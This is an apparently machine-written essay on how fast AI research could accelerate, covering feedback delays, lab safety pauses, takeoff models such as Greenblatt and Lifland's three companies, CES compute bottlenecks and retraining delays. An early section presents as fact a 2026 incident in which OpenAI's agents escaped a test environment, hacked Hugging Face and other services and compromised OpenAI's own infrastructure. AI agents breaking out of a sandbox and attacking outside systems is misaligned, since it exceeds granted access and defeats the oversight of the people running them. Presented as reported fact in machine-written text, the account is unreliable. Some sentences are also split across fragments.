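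Laboratories usually train the next model while they wait for feedback, so slow feedback rarely stops work. It arrives too late for that model, so they use it for a later one. If useful feedback takes six weeks and a laboratory makes a new model every two weeks, the feedback will be about a model three generations old. A laboratory could rely on early signs, such as users' first ratings, but these may favour a model that users like at first but later find disappointing.

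### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a software service that its training relied on. It soon restored the service with more restrictions, but computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Forlini reports that the company had never paused any part of AI development over safety before.

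By contrast, the restrictions of 7 August, prompted by Astra's possibly critical hacking abilities, mostly shifted GPUs to other models. Astra-class models lost 59.2 percent of their GPUs, but use by other models rose by 17.2 percent. That rise offset about 85 percent of the loss, so total use fell by only about 2 percent. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the GPUs in the work OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

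Controls can stop research or redirect it, depending on what they cover. The July shutdown hit a service that many projects needed and had no substitute for. The August restrictions covered one class of models, so researchers used their chips for other models. OpenAI expects researchers to do this whenever new controls leave other uses open. A rule that applies only to the most dangerous model would therefore slow work on that model much more than it slowed the laboratory's research as a whole.

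GPUs are an imperfect measure of research, though. Researchers presumably gave those chips to Astra because they expected to learn the most from it, so the work that replaced it was probably less valuable to them. The August figures also cover only one week and don't measure the delay to Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the pause and extra safety work had delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks". On 18 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

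Some of the redirected work was the purpose of the pause. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs that tested the new safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet its critical threshold, and it released Astra two days later with stronger protections. The new monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing that it monitors, but with enough spare chips it need not make a run take longer.

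### Whether the gates are worth the time

The main argument against these gates is that competitors may not spend the same time on them, and this argument has already affected policy. An earlier draft of the US executive order reportedly asked for up to 90 days of government access before a release. Trump withdrew that draft, reportedly because he was concerned it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese models, and the signed version allowed 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

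*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems". In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), he says it is urgent to prepare for similar models from outside OpenAI. On this view, a laboratory that pauses alone may leave defenders with weaker tools when somebody less careful catches up.

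But Pachocki also argues for slowing down, saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until laboratories share safety standards, and expects progress to be "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". The delay would then be useful, because it would be used to find out whether it is safe to continue. Transformer similarly argues for outside testing, because without it the public has only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 is safe. Transformer considers this unacceptable now that models pose risks to national security.

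Kahn finds Pachocki's two positions somewhat contradictory. They fit together better if the same rules bind everyone, since a pause that all laboratories observe gives none of them a lead. Pachocki wants governments to make the companies' voluntary safety policies mandatory, with outside auditors and international coordination. Competition is a strong argument against one laboratory pausing alone, but it is an argument against a shared pause only if some laboratories would cheat or not join.

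A company can cancel a safety test in an afternoon, but it cannot get the result of a training run before the run's updates have finished. This difference is important for forecasts of AI progress, because people can choose to remove approval and testing steps. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Outside testing is voluntary, and a researcher quoted in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) attributes short testing windows to the testers' need to stay on good terms with the companies.

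People can also add new required checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would add a check during training as well as after it. Such checks limit the speed of research only as long as people keep them, and people will be more tempted to drop them as AI researchers get faster.

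### Data limits and slow contact with the world

Even a laboratory that removed every gate might still have to wait for data from the outside world. Forethought accepts that data will slow a software intelligence explosion, but argues that it won't stop progress from accelerating. Software progress largely consists of getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Forethought expects two main difficulties:

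- Today's laboratories improve their data by drawing on human experts and the software that people have built. Once AI surpasses the best people, it will have to create better data than any that exists.
- Current models understand the transformer from millions of human explanations and examples. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written any of these, so the AI may be worse at using its own invention than at using older methods.

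Forethought argues that each difficulty makes every later step harder by roughly the same proportion, so if each step would otherwise have been shorter than the last, it still will be. Forethought would be surprised if data made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, but thinks data might significantly delay the automation of AI research that comes before it.

The argument depends on the delay shrinking along with the steps. The table uses invented numbers in which each step of progress takes half as long as the last. It compares a delay that shrinks in proportion to the steps with a fixed delay, such as the time needed to see how something works out in the world.

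| Step | Months with no data problem | If each step takes 50% longer | If each step needs an extra two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 6 to 10 together | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10.5 |

The two kinds of delay look similar for the first few steps. After that, progress keeps accelerating with the proportional delay, but with the fixed delay every step still takes at least two months.

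Reed argues for something closer to the fixed wait. Reed writes that AI gets good at what it can practise, but for most tasks the internet holds descriptions of the work instead of records of someone doing it. Training on descriptions is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed thinks simulation can't fill the gap, because AI can't judge its own progress at a task it doesn't yet understand, and because nobody knows what customers or rivals will do until they do it. An AI that improved itself in isolation would get better at its own tests without getting better at the work. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will need slow and expensive use in the real world.

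Forethought's reply to this kind of objection is that methods of learning transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm could learn either game. A laboratory could develop a better way to learn on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and then apply it to real jobs. Collecting the data could also be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from.

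But those 300 years would consist of four-month recordings made at the same time. They would include thousands of decisions but none of the consequences that take a year to appear, such as whether a new product succeeds. Older records could supply some of those consequences, but not for methods that AI has just invented.

Reed's objection is stronger for medicine or business than for AI research. A laboratory doesn't need customers to find out whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, and it can watch its own AI researchers and correct them. Reed mainly claims that automated AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in every other field, which could be true even if AI software improved explosively. But slow feedback from users would hold back the software explosion too if laboratories could no longer tell from their own tests which models were better and had to rely on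 users to find out.

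## How takeoff models treat faster thinking and more researchers

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how quickly AI would improve once AI systems did the research. Modellers must decide how much research speeds up when researchers think faster, when there are more of them, and when they have more chips. Most modellers combine speed and numbers into a single measure of labour, and let a shortage of compute limit the speedup. Few set a minimum time for any experiment.

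### Three companies with the same compute

In 2025 Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compared three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | none above today's median | the usual mix | all world-class |
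| Total compute, in years of one H100 chip | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company once AI systems that match the best human researchers do all the research at 50 times human speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. By the same reasoning, AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Someone who expects SlowCorp to do terribly but AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better than NormalCorp has to explain why reducing labour from its present level would matter so much more than increasing it.

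To defend the comparison, they imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. To these aliens, a human laboratory would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. If SlowCorp really would do badly, the aliens would be wrong to conclude that better and faster researchers wouldn't help them. People have no more reason than the aliens to draw that conclusion, unless there is specific evidence that the gains run out just above the human level.

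The two steps differ in some ways. Extra staff help less as a company grows, so SlowCorp has only a fifth as many people as NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Because people also need time to get started on a project, Greenblatt expects that having a week instead of a year would hurt somewhat more than having 50 years instead of one would help.

### The runs that don't fit into a week

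Experiments make a bigger difference. SlowCorp has about 520 million chips, but it can't complete a three-month training run in its one week because the updates have to happen in order. Part of its failure would therefore come from a lack of calendar time, which more thinking could not fix. AutomatedCorp has no corresponding advantage over NormalCorp, because both have the same calendar year.

Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore these effects, so the estimate of 20 doesn't account for time spent waiting. If runs that nobody could shorten took up 5 percent of NormalCorp's critical path, then by Amdahl's law a 20-fold speedup of everything else would yield an overall speedup of about 10-fold.

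Waiting for tests also breaks the symmetry between slowing researchers down and speeding them up. In the ten-day research cycle with a five-day test, researchers who thought 50 times slower would need 255 days, or 25.5 times as long, while those who thought 50 times faster would go less than twice as fast. The aliens' story allows for specific evidence such as the length of a test.

But researchers partly choose how long their tests take. Aliens who spent 250 days thinking about each experiment would probably tolerate tests that ran for months, and they too might believe that long tests made faster thinking pointless. The symmetry still holds to the extent that faster researchers can find shorter tests that are still informative. SlowCorp would also do less badly if it had always been limited to single weeks, because it would presumably have learned to spread its training runs over far more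 chips and to automate the search for good settings. It is hard to guess how far behind NormalCorp it would then be.

Another objection is that progress is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, since methods that help small models can fail on large ones. AutomatedCorp can run no more of these experiments than NormalCorp, however much its researchers think. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives two replies. First, laboratories may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Second, algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though such large experiments became scarcer because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

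A fast laboratory could also build a smaller model. If better methods make training five times as efficient each year, a final run a thousand times smaller gives up about 4.3 years of progress. A laboratory working 20 times as fast would regain that in about eleven weeks, and it would have enough compute for a thousand times as many tests close to its final size. This works only if the smaller model can do what the researchers want to study. Researchers could hardly have developed reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, for example.

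### Counting many researchers as one faster researcher

To compare numbers with speed, modellers usually raise the number of researchers to a power, the parallelization exponent λ:

effort = (number of researchers)^λ

When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the research effort. A λ below 1 allows for duplicated work, time spent on coordination, and steps that have to wait for another researcher's result.

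| λ | 50 times as many researchers count as | 10,000 times as many count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 631 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 16 |

At λ = 0.4, multiplying the workforce by 50 does about as much as making the existing researchers 5 times faster. The staff numbers in the SlowCorp story correspond to λ = 0.7 below NormalCorp's size and λ = 0.3 above it, so each step changes the effective workforce by a factor of a little over 3.

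The predicted speedup depends heavily on whether a model applies the exponent λ to thinking speed as well as to the number of researchers. Suppose AI researchers are 50 times as numerous as today's researchers and each thinks 50 times faster. If λ is 0.4 and applies only to the number of researchers, effort rises by a factor of 50 × 50^0.4, or about 240. If the model instead treats them as 2,500 times as many ordinary researchers, effort rises by a factor of only about 23.

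No value of λ above zero sets a maximum speed. At 0.4, a laboratory would need 100,000 times as many researchers to go 100 times faster, but the formula implies that adding them would work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 to estimate technological progress in general. It also notes that λ might fall as the population of AI researchers grows. The first researchers could take the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving later ones with work that is harder to divide.

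### Combining labour with compute

Researchers also need chips. Economists often describe inputs that can partly replace each other with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For AI research it is:

speed of progress = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute and labour are measured relative to today, so both start at 1, as does the speed. The weight α gives the importance of compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a product of powers, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which enough labour can still produce any speed. When ρ is below 0, adding labour alone can raise the speed only to a ceiling.

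Amdahl's law is the case where ρ is −1 and compute stays at 1:

speed of progress = 1 / (α + (1 − α)/labour)

Here α replaces the serial fraction, and labour replaces the speedup on everything else. The table gives results for equal weights (α = 0.5) and a fixed stock of chips.

| ρ | Speed with 50 times the labour | Speed with 100,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
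| −1 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 4.9 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 5.8 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 316 | none |

Values of −0.2 and 0 give similar results at first but hugely different ones later, so today's modest speedups provide almost no evidence about whether there is a ceiling of 32 or no ceiling.

A ρ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. In Kwa's model of how researchers divide their time, Amdahl's law instead appeared at σ = 0. The values differ because a researcher who codes faster can spend the saved hours on other work, while a laboratory can't turn surplus researchers into chips. In the formula for labour and compute, σ = 0 would mean that extra labour adds nothing.

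The CES formula also matches Amdahl's law only algebraically. In the formula, doubling the chips doubles the ceiling, but more chips may not shorten a training run. A modeller who fits the formula to laboratories held up by waiting would wrongly predict that more chips would speed up their research.

### How far labour can replace chips in AI research

The CES formula became central to the debate when researchers at Epoch AI used it to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They used an estimate for American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7, so ρ is about −0.4. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, AI software could never progress more than about 6 times as fast as it does now. Forethought reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit somewhere between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

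Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. The economic studies usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also run more experiments at a given level of capability.

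Studies over longer periods also tend to find values closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever they have most of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. That may be too optimistic, since the AI would have to test new ways of working, and some of those tests would involve training runs.

Davidson also infers ρ from the maximum pace that adding researchers could achieve. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every piece of software. After discussing such possibilities with AI researchers, Davidson finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. Despite compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion,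 defined as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

Greenblatt goes further and doubts that compute and labour constrain each other so tightly. The opposing view treats research somewhat like growing wheat, where a farm with the right balance of land and water would suffer badly if it lost most of its water but gain little from more. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if AI research needed such a narrow balance, the effects should have shown up already, because the compute used in research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet and 2025. Davidson credits Greenblatt with a more extreme example, in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so replace the chips. This is impossible in practice, but it shows that a fixed ceiling on progress can't hold if the number of researchers is unlimited.

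Past growth is good evidence against the idea that total compute has to stay in proportion to labour. It is weaker evidence against the idea that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. The largest models grew along with the supply of chips, so nobody has seen what happens when laboratories can run ten million times as many near-frontier experiments.

### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

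Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can replace labour.

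In the simplest version of the estimate, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute was associated with a rise of about 2.6 percent in compute per employee. That gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, or a substitution parameter (ρ) of about 0.6, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes and that fixed compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

Their other version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training. Chips became cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that even unlimited labour would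 not speed up progress at all without more near-frontier experiments.

The two results imply different conditions for an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion can happen when the returns to research are high enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate without limit only if each advance makes the next proportional improvement easier. If that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

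The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when research got a third as much as training. They assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so it largely guarantees the result that companies don't change that number when prices change. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

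Whitfill has also agreed that σ may change over time, which would make it risky to apply an estimate from human laboratories to much larger automated ones. Even a perfect estimate would not establish the serial limit, because it would describe how companies divided their money between people and chips without measuring how long they had to wait for each experiment.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025, which replaced the *AI 2027* forecast, combines λ, the CES formula and research taste. It calculates progress in roughly these steps:

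1. Divide coding into many tasks, share them between people and AI, and add up the work with a CES formula. Its ρ is −2, so progress on one task can make up for very little on another.
2. Raise the total coding labour to the power λ, about 0.5. A hundred times the labour then counts as ten times the speed.
3. Combine the result with the compute available for experiments, using another CES formula with a ρ of about −0.155. This gives the experiment throughput.
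4. Multiply by research taste, which measures how much a laboratory gains from each experiment.
5. Convert this research effort into better software, with a penalty for ideas getting harder to find.

Unlimited coding labour would therefore speed up research only up to a limit. The forecasters are very unsure of that limit, with a 90 percent range from a speedup of 2 times to 201 times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that coding automation matters less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. The earlier timelines forecast had left out experiment compute, and including it delayed the expected date of a superhuman coder by about a year.

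Beyond that point, most of the acceleration has to come from taste. Better taste lets AI design better software, which improves its taste further. If this loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or coders. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, and it occurs in 38 percent of simulations that use Lifland's estimates. In the median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before. Growing compute and further automation could still carry AI to superintelligence.

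The December model does not include time spent waiting for runs, so a modelled laboratory with enough throughput and taste can progress at any speed until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The model also does not distinguish thinking speed from number of copies. Fifty copies of an AI coder supply as much labour as one copy that works 50 times faster, and applying λ reduces either amount from 50 to about 7.

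In 2026 the forecasters added the time needed to train each leading model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. One of them also sets a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of the simulations, in case the equations omit other serial bottlenecks. The six-month figure is a guess, but a minimum takeoff time is the right quantity to estimate.

### Simpler models and tasks that only people can do

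METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to 8. In the simpler model, AI never automates all of AI research, and people concentrate on the tasks that remain. When AI does 99 percent of the tasks, people can put 100 times as much labour into each of the others. Kwa then raises this labour to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35, based on the model's assumptions. With fixed compute, automating 99 percent of the work would therefore make research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Much of the forecast growth comes from more chips.

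Kwa's formula multiplies powers of labour and compute, so it predicts infinitely fast progress with infinite compute. Lifland considers that implausible. Kwa replies that reaching superintelligence with infinite compute would still take days to weeks, a speedup of perhaps 100 to 1,000 times. That answer includes a minimum time that the formula lacks.

Economists have studied similar limits in broader models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

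*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a less favourable case, in which AI becomes far more productive at automated tasks, but the part of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly and eventually limits how fast research can go. The paper also distinguishes AI efficiency, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, much like population growth, from AI capability, which alone does not add researchers.

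Cunningham and colleagues add compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and data as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one could limit what the others contribute. For example, a laboratory could have plenty of chips to run its AI researchers but too few for their experiments. All these inputs are quantities, though, and the models do not cover what happens when a laboratory has enough of each but has to wait for a result.

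### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Trammell objects that standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if it has enough inputs. With a constant λ, each doubling of the inputs speeds progress up by the same proportion, however many times the inputs have already doubled. In a paper called *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell proposes that the amount of research effort a field can absorb at any moment has a ceiling:

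effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, ceiling on parallel work)

What Trammell calls parallelization technology determines the ceiling. This covers anything that helps researchers divide work and combine the results, such as the factory simulator or software for coordinating agents.

Once AI does the research, better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress accelerates also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. In a hypothetical example, each doubling of software quality doubles the raw research input, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the one before. The ceiling already limits the laboratory at the start, and the first doubling takes six months.

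| Each doubling of software quality raises the ceiling | Months for the 5th doubling | Months for the 10th | Months for the first ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 | 0.5 | 22.6 |
| 1.8 times | 2.9 | 1.2 | 30.2 |
| 1.5 times | 6 | 6 | 60 |

These rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as quickly as the raw inputs, the usual explosion happens. If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than research gets harder, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it only keeps pace with the difficulty of research, automation may produce faster growth that never accelerates. In this example, a rise of less than 1.5 times would make each doubling take longer than the last.

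Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling sharply at first. New copies of an AI don't need years of training, and they can share code, records and results directly. Progress might look unlimited for some time before the ceiling begins to matter. The ceiling on numbers also doesn't rule out advances in AI from better individual researchers. And AI researchers might become more varied. Today's copies tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

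Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then give the agents better coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. Fixing the period helps separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

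The paper also suggests studying past NanoGPT records. If two improvements work equally well in either order, people could have found them at the same time, but if one helps only after the other is in place, it probably had to come second. Prime Intellect's agents have already found some improvements that depend on order in this way.

These would be useful experiments, but a NanoGPT run now takes less than two minutes, so they would mostly measure coordination. Researchers could also give several groups of agents the same number of runs, with one group getting each result immediately, another after an hour, and a third after a day. Comparing the groups would show how much progress depends on latency when compute is not the constraint.

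### Which models include thinking speed and waiting

*Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulation that gives each experiment its own running time. Ten research teams represent a company and choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has an expected gain and takes time to design, program, run and analyse. Better AI speeds up all the researchers' work but not the run, except that better monitoring can shorten it.

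Suppose a team can have at most three experiments under way at once, each experiment needs five days of work and then a five-day run, and monitoring stays the same. Human researchers who work on one experiment while earlier ones run would complete one every five days. Researchers who needed no time for the work would complete three every five days, so the team could go at most three times as fast.

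The simulation may overstate how much waiting for experiments slows research, because teams choose experiments by the expected gain per hour of their own work and ignore how long each experiment runs. Faster researchers therefore have no reason to prefer shorter runs. According to the document, the choice should ideally include running time. The simulation may also understate the delay, because its experiments don't depend on each other's results, so no team has to make a long series of discoveries in order.

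| Model | Does thinking speed enter separately from headcount? | Does any experiment have a minimum duration? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and Lifland's three companies | yes | no, by instruction to the reader |
| Forethought's CES calculation | no | no |
| Whitfill and Wu | no | no |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | no | no, though a 2026 update adds training time |
| METR's simpler model | no | no |
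| Trammell | no | no, but the ceiling limits speed at any given level of technology |
| *Pseudocode for the model* | yes, with a fixed number of teams | yes, though better monitoring can reduce it |

An accurate forecast has to include both thinking speed, which raises the estimate, and waiting, which lowers it. Suppose a laboratory has 50 times today's number of researchers, each thinking 50 times faster, and enough chips for every experiment. Let λ be 0.5, and let runs that nobody can shorten take up 5 percent of the original critical path. A model that counts speed as extra headcount gives a speedup of 50. Counting speed separately raises the speedup to about 350, and adding the wait cuts it to 19.

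The two omissions partly cancel here, but less so as thinking gets faster. If the researchers thought 500 times faster than people, the model would predict a speedup of 158 with neither feature, but still just under 20 with both.

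## How much retraining each new model would slow an accelerating loop

An AI researcher might discover a better training method in an afternoon, but the method won't improve the AI researchers themselves until a laboratory trains a new model with it. If that takes three months, the AI systems doing the research get an upgrade only every three months. Some people conclude that the feedback loop could never run faster than the time it takes to train a new model.

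The most detailed reply is Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note. He concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

### Using one doubling to shorten the runs

Davidson first ignores retraining and asks how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of software progress doubles. The estimate is very roughly five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. The argument then adds retraining:

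1. Each cycle has two steps, improving the software and training a new model with it. To double the overall pace, a laboratory has to halve the time both take.
2. Five doublings of software halve the first step, because the AI systems doing the work are now better at it.
3. One more doubling can halve the second. Laboratories normally use such a gain to train a better model in the same time, but they could train an equally good model with half the compute, and so in half the time.
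4. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

If software would otherwise have to double only once for the pace to double, retraining would mean it had to double twice. So retraining matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month and each later one is shorter by the same proportion. If the pace doubles every n doublings, all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 2^(−1/n)) months. The total is finite even though the number of doublings is not. (Real software would reach some limit first.)

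| Doublings needed without retraining | With retraining | Total months without | Total months with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Davidson assumes the two steps happen strictly one after the other. In practice, researchers keep improving software while a model trains, so the delay could be smaller. But they can't apply most of what they discover during that run until the next one, and they have only the old model to help them while the new one trains.

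### Starting with a 100-day run

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives a much longer delay. It begins just after a laboratory has finished a 100-day training run that produced an AI able to do all AI research. At that point, software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI further. A second version has no retraining, so every new algorithm improves the AI immediately. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinite capability.

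| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if a training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Most of the delay comes at the start, because new training adds slowly to the training the AI has already had. In the first 60 days, half the chips can add only 30 percent to the compute used in the original 100-day run, and even with better algorithms, the AI's effective training compute rises only 1.6-fold.

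In the spreadsheet, the laboratory keeps training the same AI with each new algorithm. This is optimistic, because a new architecture may require starting from scratch. If algorithms had become twice as efficient, a fresh run on half the chips would take 100 days just to match the old model.

If the pace doubles every three doublings, retraining lengthens 5 months to 16 in the spreadsheet, while the first analysis predicts a delay of only about 30 percent. The results differ because the first analysis assumes laboratories shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would already have shrunk to about ten days by the time software was improving ten times as fast. The spreadsheet starts at the tenfold pace with the run still at its original length, which makes sense only if full automation arrives suddenly.

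A laboratory would probably end up somewhere in between. Halving a 100-day run makes the model available 50 days sooner but gives up one doubling of efficiency, so it is worthwhile only if software efficiency doubles in less than 50 days. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that put the doubling time at six to eight months. Even at twice that speed, halving the run would leave the laboratory worse off. At the spreadsheet's pace of one doubling a month, the formula for the longest sensible training run gives about 43 days. That is much closer to Davidson's 30-day case than to his 100-day case, so a twofold slowdown seems more likely than a threefold one.

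### Whether a run can shrink as fast as its compute

All this assumes that a run needing half the compute takes half the time. Davidson notes that if laboratories can't parallelise training well enough, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

The assumption looks reasonable for pretraining, at least for a while. If a better method needs half as much text, the run needs about half as many updates. If the method reduces the computation per update, the number of updates stays the same, and the chips have to finish each one in half the time. By the simplified estimate of hardware delays, a 54-day run could not be shortened to less than about 56 minutes. Ten halvings would bring it to 76 minutes, so the run time could halve several times before this limit matters, though chips would start to sit idle well before the tenth halving.

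Reinforcement learning is harder to shorten than pretraining, because the model has to write long answers one token at a time. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days of pretraining and then 23 days of reinforcement learning. If it cuts pretraining to ten days but can't shorten the reinforcement learning, the total falls from 123 days to 33, which is less than four times as fast. Algorithms that only save arithmetic in pretraining would not reduce those 23 days, but asynchronous training or faster generation could.

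Smaller runs may also lose some of the benefit of better algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain changes steadily with scale, halving the 10^25 run reduces it only from 4 to about 3.7, but ten halvings reduce it to about 1.8. Davidson thinks the effect on an intelligence explosion is probably small, but this depends on a guess about how companies measure algorithmic progress. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

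Frontier models may no longer need the largest training runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. At the average speed of Grok 3's training run, 10^26 operations would take about 26 days. But Anthropic may have trained on fewer chips for longer and kept the rest for experiments.

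### Improvements that need no new base model

A laboratory can also improve its AI researchers without pretraining a new model. The durations below are rough estimates.

| Improvement | Time before researchers benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools | hours to days | the model's existing abilities |
| Cheaper inference (running the model) | days to weeks | gives more or faster copies, not smarter ones |
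| Post-training | days to weeks | the quality of the base model and the tasks |
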